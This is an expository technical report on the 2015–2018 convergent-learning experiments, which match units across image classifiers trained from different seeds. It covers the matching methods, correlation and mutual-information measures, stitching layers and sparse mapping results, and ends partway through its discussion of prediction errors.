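# Matching Units Across Image Classifiers Trained from Different Seeds: The Convergent-Learning Experiments of 2015–2018

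## The question and the tools available before 2015

Convergent learning is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to learn the same features. The term comes from *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015). They trained one image classifier four times from different random starting weights, then compared the four resulting networks unit by unit. Over the next three years, other groups made similar comparisons with other methods, and some reached much more negative conclusions. Whether networks learn the same features matters to anyone who studies their internals, because a description of one network is much more useful if it also holds for others.

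### What AlexNet computes

The classifier was a close copy of AlexNet, a network that takes a photograph and returns 1,000 scores, one for each category in the ImageNet collection of labeled images. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes AlexNet as having five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected layers, with about 60 million adjustable numbers, called weights.

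The input is a grid of 227 by 227 pixels with three color values each. The first layer, conv1, has 96 filters, each a block of 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. The network places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant. If the sum is negative, the network replaces it with zero, a step called rectification. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the process. The filter fits in 55 positions across and 55 down, so it produces a map of 3,025 numbers, which are large where the image resembles the pattern in the weights, such as an edge at a certain angle.

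Each later layer applies the same operation to the previous layer's maps. After conv1, conv2 and conv5, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighborhood, which shrinks the maps. The filter sizes below come from the chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, and the other figures come from Li and colleagues.

| Layer | Units | Filter width and height | Map per unit |
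|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 11 × 11 | 55 × 55 |
| conv2 | 256 | 5 × 5 | 27 × 27 |
| conv3 | 384 | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 |
| conv4 | 384 | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 |
| conv5 | 256 | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 |

In this report, a unit is either one channel of a convolutional layer, meaning one filter and its map, or one neuron of a fully connected layer. An activation is the number a unit outputs for a given image and, in a convolutional layer, at a given position. AlexNet's five convolutional layers have 1,376 units by this definition. Krizhevsky and colleagues gave a figure of 650,000 neurons for the whole network because they counted every position of every map separately. Channels are the natural count here because all 3,025 positions of a conv1 map share one set of weights and so detect the same pattern.

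Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce errors on labeled photographs. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, here mainly the initial weights. With a different seed, the 60 million weights start and end at different values.

### Equal accuracy and what it leaves open

Where the networks end up after training seems to make almost no difference to their performance. Li and colleagues' four networks gave their highest score to the correct category on 58.65, 58.73, 58.79 and 58.84 percent of the validation images (images kept out of training), a spread of 0.19 percentage points.

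All four runs may have found the same features, or each may have found its own set that works equally well. Accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) makes the more general point that networks can perform well with quite different sensitivities to shape and texture. Answering the question therefore requires comparing the networks' internal parts, and the obvious way to do that doesn't work.

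### Why unit 7 is not unit 7

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ -x_1 + 3x_2), \qquad y = 4h_1 + 10h_2$$

For the input (2, 1), the hidden activations are 3 and 1, and the output is 12 + 10 = 22. If we exchange the two hidden units, the first gets the incoming weights (−1, 3), the second gets (2, −1), and the outgoing weights swap too, so $y = 10h_1 + 4h_2$. The hidden activations for the same input are then 1 and 3, and the output is 10 + 12 = 22. The output is also unchanged for every other input, because the final sum contains the same two terms in the other order.

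Reordering a layer's units, together with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, a property called permutation symmetry. The 96 units of conv1 alone can be ordered in about 10<sup>150</sup> ways. Random initialization draws every unit's weights in the same way, so a vertical-edge filter is as likely to develop at unit 7 as at unit 70. Unit 7 of one network and unit 7 of another therefore share only an index, and researchers must pair the units before comparing them.

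If we ignore this and average the two versions in the example weight by weight, both hidden units get the incoming weights (0.5, 1) and the outgoing weight 7. For the input (2, 1), the averaged network returns 28, although both original versions return 22. As a practical reason for their study, Li and colleagues noted that averaging the weights of networks that train in parallel works badly and might work better if the units were matched first.

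### Activation correlation

To pair units one needs a measure of how alike two of them are. The measure in most of these studies is the Pearson correlation of the two units' activations over the same images. Let $X_i$ be the activation of unit $i$ in the first network and $Y_j$ the activation of unit $j$ in the same layer of the second. Then

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(X_i - \mu_i)(Y_j - \nu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\tau_j}$$

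where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all images and, in a convolutional layer, over all positions in the map; $\mu_i$ and $\nu_j$ are the two mean activations; and $\sigma_i$ and $\tau_j$ are the standard deviations. The value is 1 when the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. For conv1 this makes a table of 96 × 96 = 9,216 correlations between two networks.

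If one unit outputs 0, 1, 2 and 5 on four images and another outputs 0, 10, 20 and 50, their correlation is 1. Multiplying a unit's activations by ten multiplies both the covariance in the numerator and that unit's standard deviation in the denominator by ten, so the factor cancels.

That is appropriate here because a unit's scale is often as arbitrary as its place in the list. In the small network above, doubling the weights into $h_1$ and halving the weight out of it would leave the output unchanged. However, the measure captures only linear relations, and only on the images used to compute it, so two units that agree on photographs might still disagree on other inputs.

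### Local and distributed codes

Pairing single units makes sense only if single units carry features, which is called a local code. Between 2013 and 2015, researchers disagreed about whether networks used a local code or a distributed one, in which a feature is spread over several units and no single unit is enough to detect it.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that meaning lies in the space of a layer's activations as a whole and not in the individual units. A layer's activations for an image form a vector. The activation of unit $i$ is that vector's component along one axis, but the vector can also be measured along a random direction, which is a random weighted sum of all the units. They collected the held-out images that scored highest along single-unit axes and along random directions, first in a network for handwritten digits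 and then in AlexNet. Both kinds of collection looked coherent, with digits that had the same stroke or photographs that shared a theme. If they were right, two networks could learn the same space and still have no matching units.

The evidence for what a unit detected was a visual judgment of a few top-scoring images, which is a weak test. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) explained why in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, where they were discussing other visualization methods. Even if a unit's ten top-scoring images all show cats, we don't know how it responds to other cats. By their stricter standard, a "grandmother cell" for cats (a term from neuroscience) should respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else. Among the 256 units of conv5, they found units that came near this standard for only a few of 20 object classes, such as bicycle,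 person, car and cat.

They then counted how many conv5 units a simple linear classifier needed to reach 90 percent of the performance it had with all 256. Before any further training on those 20 classes, the count was 15 for person and 20 for cat, but 80 for bird and 100 for cow and for sofa. Most classes needed about 30 to 40. Agrawal and colleagues interpreted this as a mostly distributed code with a few exceptions.

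Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) took the other side in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They studied a network with AlexNet's architecture that had been trained on 2.4 million photographs to recognize 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Crowd workers looked at the 60 image regions that most strongly activated a unit, named their common theme and marked the regions that didn't fit. In each layer, about 60 percent of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75 percent of their regions. Many of the themes in the later layers were objects, although the network had been trained without object labels.

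The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Whether a code is local depends on the feature in question. A unit that detects beds is a local code for beds and one part of a distributed code for bedrooms. Similarly, a conv5 unit that contributes only a little to recognizing cows may be an excellent detector of something that isn't one of the 20 classes. The crowd workers also saw only each unit's strongest responses, so Zhou and colleagues measured how pure those responses were, not how many beds the unit missed.

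Later work added evidence but did not settle the dispute. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a finding that single-unit directions match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do, which counts against the strong claim of Szegedy and colleagues. But *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and that particular combinations of neurons can often isolate one feature where a single neuron doesn't. Both observations can hold, because those combinations are not random directions.

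Training from several seeds provides evidence that doesn't depend on human judgment about what a unit means. If a network's units are just one of many equally good sets of axes for a space, training from a new seed should produce a different set, and single units should fail to match. If the same unit appears in run after run, something favors that axis. There is some reason to expect this, because rectification acts on each unit separately. A network's units can be reordered freely, but they generally can't be mixed without changing what the network computes. Li and colleagues described three possible outcomes. If every unit had a single match in the other network, that would suggest a local code. If matching a unit required a weighted sum of very many units, that would suggest a fully distributed code, and if it required a sum of just a few, the code would be somewhere in between.

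### Stitching two networks together

Before the convergent-learning experiments, Lenc and Vedaldi came closest to answering the question in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), which compared whole layers. They built hybrids of two networks to test whether the networks captured the same visual information despite having entirely different weights.

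The procedure cuts both networks after the same convolutional layer and joins the lower part of the first to the upper part of the second through a new "stitching" layer. Both halves stay frozen while the stitching layer is trained on ImageNet images to make the hybrid classify correctly. At each position in the feature map, this layer replaces the channel values with weighted sums of them, using the same weights at every position. Connecting two 384-channel layers takes 384 × 384 = 147,456 weights. Because the stitching layer is linear, it can reorder, rescale and mix the lower half's outputs, but it has no rectification of its own to build new features.

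The upper half of every hybrid came from AlexNet. The lower half came from another network, trained on ImageNet, on the Places scene photographs, or on a mixture of both. The figures are top-1 errors, the share of ImageNet validation images for which the network gives a wrong category the highest score. The intact AlexNet had an error of 0.43.

| Cut after | Lower half: ImageNet | Lower half: mixture | Lower half: Places |
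|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| conv2 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| conv3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| conv4 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| conv5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

When Lenc and Vedaldi joined the halves without a stitching layer, the error exceeded 99 percent. Random guessing among 1,000 categories gives 99.9 percent, so the upper half performed close to chance when the channels were in an unfamiliar arrangement. With the stitching layer, the two ImageNet networks were interchangeable at conv1, but lost three points of accuracy from conv2 to conv4 and seven at conv5. The Places network lost much more at the later cuts, which fits their view that early layers are generic and later ones depend on the task.

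So the lower half of one network contains most of the information that the upper half of another needs, in a form that a linear map can convert. But this doesn't show whether individual units match. Suppose the first network has units $a_1$ and $a_2$, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the second has $b_1 = a_1 + a_2$ and $b_2 = a_1 - a_2$. No unit of one network correlates with a unit of the other at more than about 0.71, but a stitching layer can convert the first pair into the second exactly. The conversion would also be exact if the second network had the same units as the first in a different order. Lenc and Vedaldi reported the errors of their hybrid networks but not the weights their stitching layers learned, so we can't tell from their results whether the units were reordered or thoroughly mixed.

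More recent work suggests some caution even about whole layers. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) trained ten copies of ResNet-18, a later image classifier, from different seeds on small images. They checked whether the best-performing stitch between two copies joined corresponding layers. It did so in only 35 percent of cases, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing among the eight candidate layers. When they instead fitted the linear map to reproduce the second network's activations, and scored it by how closely it did so, they identified the right layer in 92.5 percent of cases.

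Their explanation is that a stitching layer trained on the classification task can produce activations that the upper half classifies correctly even though they are unlike any it normally receives. Lenc and Vedaldi trained their stitching layers this way. Their low errors are still good evidence that the information was present, but weaker evidence that the two layers represented it in the same way.

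Their networks also differed in more than the seed. They described the representations as having a "similar, but not identical, structure", and in two of the three cases the training images differed as well. These differences make the agreement at conv1 more impressive, if anything, but they leave the cause of the seven-point loss at conv5 unclear. The loss might come from the different architecture, or it might occur between any two training runs. Distinguishing these explanations requires networks that differ only in the seed. Li and colleagues trained such networks in 2015 and used them both to pair units one to one and to fit a version of the stitching layer restricted to few weights.

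## One-to-one matching of units in four AlexNets, 2015

Li and colleagues trained their four networks, Net1 to Net4, on the photographs from the 2012 ImageNet recognition contest. All four came close to the original AlexNet's accuracy of 59.3 percent.

Li and colleagues first presented this work at a 2015 NIPS workshop, where they paired units one to one and clustered them into groups. Their final paper, from 2016, adds a method that predicts a unit in one network from a few units in another. One-to-one pairing is the strictest of these tests because it succeeds only where a single unit in each network carries the same feature.

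### Two changes to AlexNet

The original AlexNet was too large for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor (GPU), so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of each layer's units on one GPU and half on another. To limit communication between the GPUs, they had the units of conv2, conv4 and conv5 take input only from the half of the previous layer on the same GPU. Each conv2 filter therefore took input from 48 of the 96 conv1 maps, while each conv3 filter took input from all 256 conv2 maps.

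This wiring influences what the units learn. Voss and colleagues (2021) report in *Branch Specialization* that in AlexNet's first layer, black-and-white edge filters form on one GPU and detectors of broad color patches on the other. The same division appears consistently when AlexNet is retrained, and it also appears in other architectures with a split first layer and in networks trained on the Places scene photographs. They suspect a feedback loop in which a branch's early units develop features that its later units can use, while the later units build on the features the early ones supply.

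Li and colleagues removed the split, so every unit took input from all units of the previous layer. They wanted to study only the groups that arise in training. If they had kept the split, two networks might have shown the same grouping of color and edge units only because both had the same wiring.

The split would also have restricted the permutation symmetry described above. A conv1 unit on one GPU could not have swapped places with a unit on the other, because each GPU's conv2 units receive only that GPU's maps. Without the split, it makes sense to search over all pairings. Going by the filter sizes, removing the split adds about 1.4 million weights to AlexNet's 60 million.

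Without the split, a network probably still tends to separate color from black-and-white features. Voss and colleagues also examined InceptionV1, an image classifier whose first two layers have no split, and found that color units and black-and-white units tend to connect to different units in the second layer. Their observation about retraining is evidence of convergent learning at a coarser level than the single unit, since the same kinds of feature form in every run but a particular edge filter may not.

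The other change concerns a step called local response normalization, which divides each activation by a quantity that depends on the units next to it in the list. Krizhevsky and colleagues defined it as

$$b_i = \frac{a_i}{\left(k + \alpha \sum_j a_j^2\right)^{\beta}}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ at some position, $b_i$ is the normalized activation, and the sum covers unit $i$ and its two neighbors on either side, at the same position. They set $k = 2$, $\alpha = 10^{-4}$ and $\beta = 0.75$. With these values, an activation of 100 becomes about 44 if the four neighbors are at zero, and about 23 if they are also at 100.

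AlexNet applies local response normalization after conv1 and conv2, before pooling. Li and colleagues applied it after pooling, which was the default order in Caffe, the software they used. This change has no significant effect on accuracy. They compared conv1 and conv2 activations from the full maps, before normalization and pooling.

Normalization makes the permutation symmetry inexact in AlexNet. The sum runs over neighbors in the list of units, so reordering the units changes which activations enter which sum, and this changes the network's function. However, the order of the units is arbitrary, as Krizhevsky and colleagues noted, so there is still no reason to expect a given feature at a given index.

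### What the study measured

Li and colleagues ran each network on all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. They recorded the mean and standard deviation of each unit's activation, and the correlation between the activations of every pair of units in the same layer, both within one network and between networks. A conv1 unit has an activation at each of the 3,025 positions in its map, or about 151 million activations across all the images, and a conv3 unit has about 8.5 million. With so many observations, random sampling error can't explain a low correlation.

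The method can still miss real similarity. Li and colleagues compared each layer only with the same layer in another network, so a feature that forms in conv3 of one network and conv4 of another would count as unmatched. They also compared activations at the same position. If two filters detect the same edge a few pixels apart, their activations peak at different places and may correlate much less than the filters' similarity would suggest.

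### Mean activations across the four networks

Units' mean activations differ so much that a comparison of units has to ignore scale. Li and colleagues sorted each layer's units from the highest mean to the lowest and plotted the four networks' curves together. The most active unit in a layer had a mean ten to a hundred times that of the least active one, depending on the layer. The curves were similar between networks. Li and colleagues called the distributions "almost identical" in the abstract, but wrote more cautiously of a "rough overall correspondence" in the supplement. The curves differed most at the top, where the most active unit's mean ranged across the four networks from 98 to 130 in conv1 and from 49 to 120 in conv2.

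Similar curves are weak evidence for similar features. Sorting discards the record of which unit produced which value, so two networks with quite different filters could have the same curve. The photographs could also explain part of the agreement more simply, because coarse patterns in them carry more energy on average than fine ones. The conv1 filters for coarse patterns were therefore the most active, as they would be in any set of filters that covers the same range from coarse to fine.

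The individual units at the top of the lists differed between networks. Net1's two most active conv1 filters responded to uniform patches of black or light blue, but none of the top eight in Net2 or Net3 did. The most active edge filter was horizontal in Net1 and Net4, and vertical in Net2 and Net3. In conv2, a unit for horizontal lines had a mean activation of 121.8 in Net1, while similar units in Net2 and Net4 had means of 27.2 and 26.9.

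Li and colleagues found this surprising, partly because all filters had the same weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training. Pairing the most active unit of one network with the most active unit of another would produce many wrong pairs. The activation correlation avoids this problem because it ignores scale.

### Two ways to pair units

Li and colleagues used the table of correlations between Net1 and Net2 to pair units in two ways. To illustrate the difference, suppose a layer has three units in each network: a, b and c in Net1, and x, y and z in Net2.

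| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Semi-matching pairs each Net1 unit with its most correlated unit in Net2, and several Net1 units can share a partner. Here a and b both pair with x, c pairs with y, and z is unused. The correlations sum to 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4.

The result depends on the direction. If we start from Net2, x matches a, while y and z both match c, and the sum is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.9. Li and colleagues published results for matching from Net1 to Net2.

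One-to-one matching pairs all the units so that each is used exactly once and the summed correlation is as large as possible. Three units allow six pairings:

| Partner of a | Partner of b | Partner of c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | z | y | 1.8 |
| z | x | y | 1.6 |
| x | y | z | 1.5 |
| y | x | z | 1.3 |
| y | z | x | 0.5 |
| z | y | x | 0.5 |

The correlations in the best one-to-one matching sum to 1.8. It pairs b with z, at a correlation of 0.2, although b had a partner at 0.8 under semi-matching. The sum for a one-to-one matching can never exceed the sum for the semi-matching, which gives every Net1 unit its best partner.

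In this example, Net2 has a unit, x, that responds in much the same way as b, but the matching has already paired x with a. Li and colleagues suspected that this often happens in real networks. They gave the hypothetical case of Net1 using six units to cover the variety of human faces while Net2 uses five. A one-to-one matching could then find good partners for five of the six units, but would have to pair the sixth with an almost unrelated unit.

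Computing both scores is therefore helpful. If a unit has a high correlation under semi-matching but a low one under one-to-one matching, the other network has at least one similar unit but too few for one-to-one matching. If both correlations are low, no single unit in the same layer of the other network behaves similarly.

### The algorithm for one-to-one matching

Semi-matching only requires finding the largest number in each row of the table. One-to-one matching is harder because the choice for one unit restricts the choices for the others, and 96 units have too many possible matchings to try them all. Li and colleagues wrote that the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds the best matching efficiently.

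That algorithm solves a different problem. Given a list of permitted pairs, it finds a matching with as many pairs as possible, regardless of how good each pair is. In a table of correlations every pair is permitted, so all six pairings in the example would count as equally good, including the two whose correlations sum to 0.5.

Finding the one-to-one matching with the largest sum of correlations is called the assignment problem, and the standard method for solving it is the Hungarian algorithm. It gives every unit in both networks a number, so that the numbers for any two units from different networks add up to at least the units' correlation. The total of the numbers is then an upper limit on the sum of any one-to-one matching. The algorithm adjusts the numbers to lower this limit until the sum of some matching equals it.

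In the example, we can give a, b and c the numbers 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, and x, y and z the numbers 0.6, 0.1 and 0. The numbers for a and x add up to exactly 0.9, those for b and x to exactly 0.8, and those for every other pair to at least that pair's correlation in the table. All six numbers add up to 1.8, so no one-to-one matching can have a higher total correlation than the one above.

Methods of this type are called primal-dual. The *Matching* documentation for NetworkX, a widely used graph library, also distinguishes the primal-dual method for finding a maximum-weight matching from the method for extending a matching with more pairs.

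The algorithm's name in the paper is probably a mistake that did not affect the results. In the notebook that Li and colleagues published with their code, the average correlation under one-to-one matching is within 0.05 of the average under semi-matching in all five convolutional layers. The semi-matching average is an upper limit, so no other one-to-one matching could have raised the average by more than 0.05. An algorithm that ignored the size of the correlations would be very unlikely to come so close.

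### Results layer by layer

Li and colleagues reported the share of Net1 units that have no partner in Net2 with a correlation above 0.5. The averages in the table below come from their notebook. The last column gives the share of units that both methods match to the same partner.

| Layer | Units | No partner above 0.5 | Average, semi-matching | Average, one-to-one | Same partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
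| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.70 | 0.66 | 73% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.56 | 0.51 | 58% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.48 | 0.45 | 62% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.37 | 0.34 | 58% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.42 | 0.38 | 64% |

About 80 of the 96 units in conv1 have a partner above 0.5 in the other network, but only about 30 of the 384 in conv4 do. Across all five layers, roughly 480 of 1,376 units, or 35 percent, have such a partner.

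In discussing the averages, Li and colleagues misleadingly wrote that the highest matches are in conv1 and conv5, with worse matches in between. But three quarters of the conv5 units have no partner above 0.5, compared with 37 percent in conv2 and 63 percent in conv3. The averages in the notebook also contradict the statement. By either method, conv5 ranks fourth of the five layers, ahead of only conv4.

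In the same paragraph, they described conv1 and conv2 as more convergent than the three later layers, which does fit the numbers. Matching gets steadily worse from conv1 to conv4 and improves slightly in conv5.

They did not establish why conv4 does worst, but they suggested a link to an earlier finding by Yosinski and others that the middle layers of such networks are the hardest to optimize. The number of units is unlikely to explain the result. Each unit has 384 possible partners in conv4 and only 96 in conv1, and having more candidates should, if anything, raise the best correlation.

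The correlations also vary widely within a layer. In conv1, they range from near 0.3 for the worst-matched units to near 1 for the best. Li and colleagues displayed the image patches that most strongly activate the eight best-matched and eight worst-matched units of each layer, next to those of their partners. The patches for the best pairs looked nearly identical in every layer, even in layers with few good matches overall, while those for the worst pairs looked unrelated.

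Li and colleagues concluded that some filters are specific to one network because training rarely produces them. The data are consistent with this but do not establish it. The researchers compared the units of Net1 with those of Net2, and a unit without a partner in Net2 might have had close partners in both Net3 and Net4. Showing that a feature is rare would require counting how many networks contain it, preferably among more than four.

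### How much the one-to-one rule costs

The one-to-one rule can't explain the poor results in the middle layers, although the example of the six face units might suggest that networks share most of their features and the rule hides this. Most conv4 units have no close partner even when partners can repeat. The average correlation in conv4 is 0.34 when each Net2 unit can be used only once, and 0.37 under semi-matching, which lets partners repeat. Dropping the rule therefore raises the average by only 0.03, while the semi-matching average falls by 0.33 between conv1 and conv4.

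The average drop is larger when counting only the units that lose their best partner. In conv1, the two methods agree on 70 of the 96 units, so the entire difference between the averages comes from the other 26, which drop by an average of about 0.15. In conv2, 108 units drop by an average of about 0.12, and in conv4, 161 units drop by an average of about 0.06.

Li and colleagues wrote that where the methods differ, one-to-one matching is often "much worse". This is true of some conv1 units, but in conv4 the average loss from requiring one-to-one matches is small, because the partners there were poor even without that requirement. Unequal numbers of similar units therefore plausibly explain some of the mismatches in the early layers, but are a minor factor in the later ones.

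### The check with mutual information

The Pearson correlation detects only linear relations, so the low scores might have been a fault of the measure. To test this, Li and colleagues repeated the semi-matching with mutual information, which measures how much the value of one variable reveals about the value of another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the probability that $X$ has the value $a$ and $Y$ has the value $b$, and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the probabilities of each value separately. If the two variables are independent, $p(a,b)$ equals $p(a)\,p(b)$, so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is zero.

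Suppose one unit outputs 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and another outputs 1, 0 and 1 on the same images. Their correlation is exactly 0, because the second unit is equally active at both ends of the first unit's range. But the first unit's output completely determines the second's, so their mutual information is about 0.92 bits, the most possible for this second unit.

To estimate the probabilities, Li and colleagues drew 60,000 random samples of paired activations and divided each unit's range into bins that each held 5 percent of its values. They added a bin for values at or near zero, which rectification makes very common.

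In conv1, seven of the eight best-matched pairs were the same as under correlation. Li and colleagues described the results as qualitatively the same overall and concluded that correlation was adequate. They had also plotted the paired activations of several conv1 and conv2 units over 5,000 images, and the relationships looked simple enough for a linear measure.

The two measures' agreement on the best pairs is good evidence that those matches are real, but weak evidence about the units without a good match. Both measures are bound to be high when two activations are almost proportional to each other, so this agreement is expected anyway. The experiment needed to test whether units with low correlations have strong nonlinear partners.

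For those units, Li and colleagues only visually compared the eight worst matches in conv1 and conv2. They did not report mutual-information results for conv3, conv4 or conv5, where the correlations are lowest, so it remains unclear how much nonlinear relations contribute to the high shares of unmatched units in those layers.

### Limits of the one-to-one results

Li and colleagues published matching results only for Net1 and Net2. Their notebook loads the correlations for all six pairs of the four networks but matches only the first pair, so we don't know how much the shares would vary between pairs. The difference between 17 percent in conv1 and 92 percent in conv4 is so large that it is unlikely to be due to the choice of pair. We can be less sure about the difference between conv4 and conv5.

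The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. The square of a correlation is the fraction of one unit's variance that a linear prediction from the other can explain, so a partner with a correlation of 0.5 explains only a quarter. If the threshold were 0.71, where a partner explains half the variance, the share of unmatched units would stay the same or rise. The ranking of the layers is more reliable than any single share, because the averages produce the same ranking without a threshold.

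A more serious problem is the lack of an untrained baseline, the score that the same procedure gives to two networks with random initial weights. That score would be above zero because two random filters whose weights happen to be mostly positive will both give larger outputs on bright patches than on dark ones, so their activations will correlate. Semi-matching then selects the best of 96 or more candidates, which raises the score further.

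Without the baseline, we can't tell how much of the 0.70 average in conv1 is due to training. We also can't tell how much of the decline toward conv4 is due to learned features diverging, because the baseline may change from layer to layer too. Later researchers measured such scores for other networks.

Li and colleagues also gave no matching results for the fully connected layers, although they collected activation statistics for the first two, fc6 and fc7, which have 4,096 units each. Computing time may have been a reason. According to the notebook, the one-to-one matching took 11 seconds for conv1 and almost 12 minutes for conv4, and the correlation table for fc6 has more than a hundred times as many entries as the one for conv4. The omission matters because fc6 alone contains most of AlexNet's weights. The last layer needs no matching because the unit at each of its 1,000 indices represents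 the same category in every network.

If a unit correlates weakly with every unit in the other network, that network may lack the feature or may spread it over several units, as in the earlier example of $b_1 = a_1 + a_2$ and $b_2 = a_1 - a_2$. One-to-one matching can't distinguish between these cases, so Li and colleagues then predicted each unit from weighted sums of units in the other network and looked for corresponding groups.

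## Predicting and grouping units that have no single partner, 2015–2016

In their 2016 paper, Li and colleagues tested whether a few units of one network can together match a unit of another network that has no single partner. They predicted each unit of Net2 from a weighted sum of Net1's units, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. If a few units are enough for a good prediction, the mapping is few-to-one. They also used two clustering methods to sort the units of both networks into small groups.

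### The mapping layer

The predictions come from a mapping layer, a 1 × 1 convolution of the same form as Lenc and Vedaldi's stitching layer. At each position, it predicts every Net2 unit in a layer from the activations of all Net1 units in the same layer:

$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{S} w_{ji}\,x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of Net1's unit $i$, $\hat{y}_j$ is the prediction for Net2's unit $j$, and $S$ is the number of units in the layer. One-to-one matching is the special case in which each row and each column of the weight table contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

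Li and colleagues trained their layer to reproduce Net2's activations, so the training did not use Net2's later layers. Lenc and Vedaldi instead trained theirs for correct classification.

Before training, Li and colleagues shifted each unit's activations to a mean of zero and scaled them to a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of activations the layer produces for one image (55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 in conv1). Without this step, the most active units would dominate the total error, and a map could have a low error while predicting the other units poorly. The scaling also gives a layer's activation vector for one image a length of about 1, so errors in different layers are roughly comparable.

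### Why the L1 penalty sets weights to zero

Training minimizes the squared prediction error plus an L1 penalty, which is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Statisticians call this combination the lasso. Its effect is easiest to follow with a single predictor. Suppose $x$ and $y$ both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation $r$ is positive. With the usual factor of one half on the squared error, the quantity to minimize is

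$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(y - wx)^2\right] + \lambda|w| = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 2rw + w^2\right) + \lambda|w|$$

The minimum is at $w = r - \lambda$ if $r$ is larger than $\lambda$, and at $w = 0$ otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a predictor with a correlation of 0.6 gets a weight of 0.5, and one with a correlation of 0.08 gets exactly zero.

A penalty on the squared weights, $\lambda w^2$, would give $w = r/(1 + 2\lambda)$. The stronger predictor would again get 0.5, but the weaker one would keep a small weight of about 0.07. The L1 penalty pushes a weight toward zero equally hard however small the weight is, while a squared penalty pushes less as the weight shrinks. In ROOT, CERN's data-analysis software, the L1 routine adds a constant to the gradient, with the same sign as the weight, and the squared version adds a multiple of the weight.

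The L1 penalty also shrinks the weights it doesn't set to zero, in this example from 0.6 to 0.5. A sparse map therefore predicts somewhat worse than the same few units could with weights fitted without the penalty.

### Prediction errors in the five layers

Li and colleagues trained a mapping layer for each convolutional layer at six penalty strengths. These are the average prediction errors after 4,500 training steps:

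| Penalty | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 0.372 | 0.434 | 0.478 | 0.484 |
| 10<sup>−5</sup> | 0.169 | 0.368 | 0.427 | 0.470 | 0.478 |
| 10<sup>−4</sup> | 0.162 | 0.337 | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.439 |
| 10<sup>−3</sup> | 0.172 | 0.392 | 0.462 | 0.477 | 0.436 |
| 10<sup>−2</sup> | 0.484 | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.489 | 0.478 |
| 10<sup>−1</sup> | 0.517 | 0.514 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.477 |

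In conv1 and conv2, a penalty of 10<sup>−3</sup> makes most of the weights zero but barely changes the error. Li and colleagues concluded that, in these two layers, one or a few units of one network can predict each unit of the other.

They chose one sparse model per layer for closer study. For conv1 they used a penalty of 10<sup>−2.6</sup> (about 0.0025), which gave an error of 0.235. An average of 4.7 Net1 units had a significant weight in each prediction. For conv2 they used a penalty of 10<sup>−3</sup>, and the average was 2.5 units.

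The maps for conv3, conv4 and conv5 predicted poorly even without a penalty. Li and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand why, drew no strong conclusion about those layers and left them out of the rest of the analysis. The few-to-one method therefore produced no usable result for the layers with the most unmatched units.

### From errors to explained variance

An error of 0.170 is hard to judge without a baseline. A map whose weights are all zero predicts every unit's mean, which is zero after the scaling. Its squared error on an image is the squared length of Net2's activation vector, or about 1. If the loss includes the usual factor of one half, this map's error would be about 0.5.

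Caffe's standard squared-error loss does include this factor. Debian's *pyloss.py*, a packaged copy of a Caffe example file, sums the squared differences, then divides by the number of images and by two. But the notebook for the paper loads finished maps and doesn't contain the training code, so it doesn't show whether Li and colleagues used this loss.

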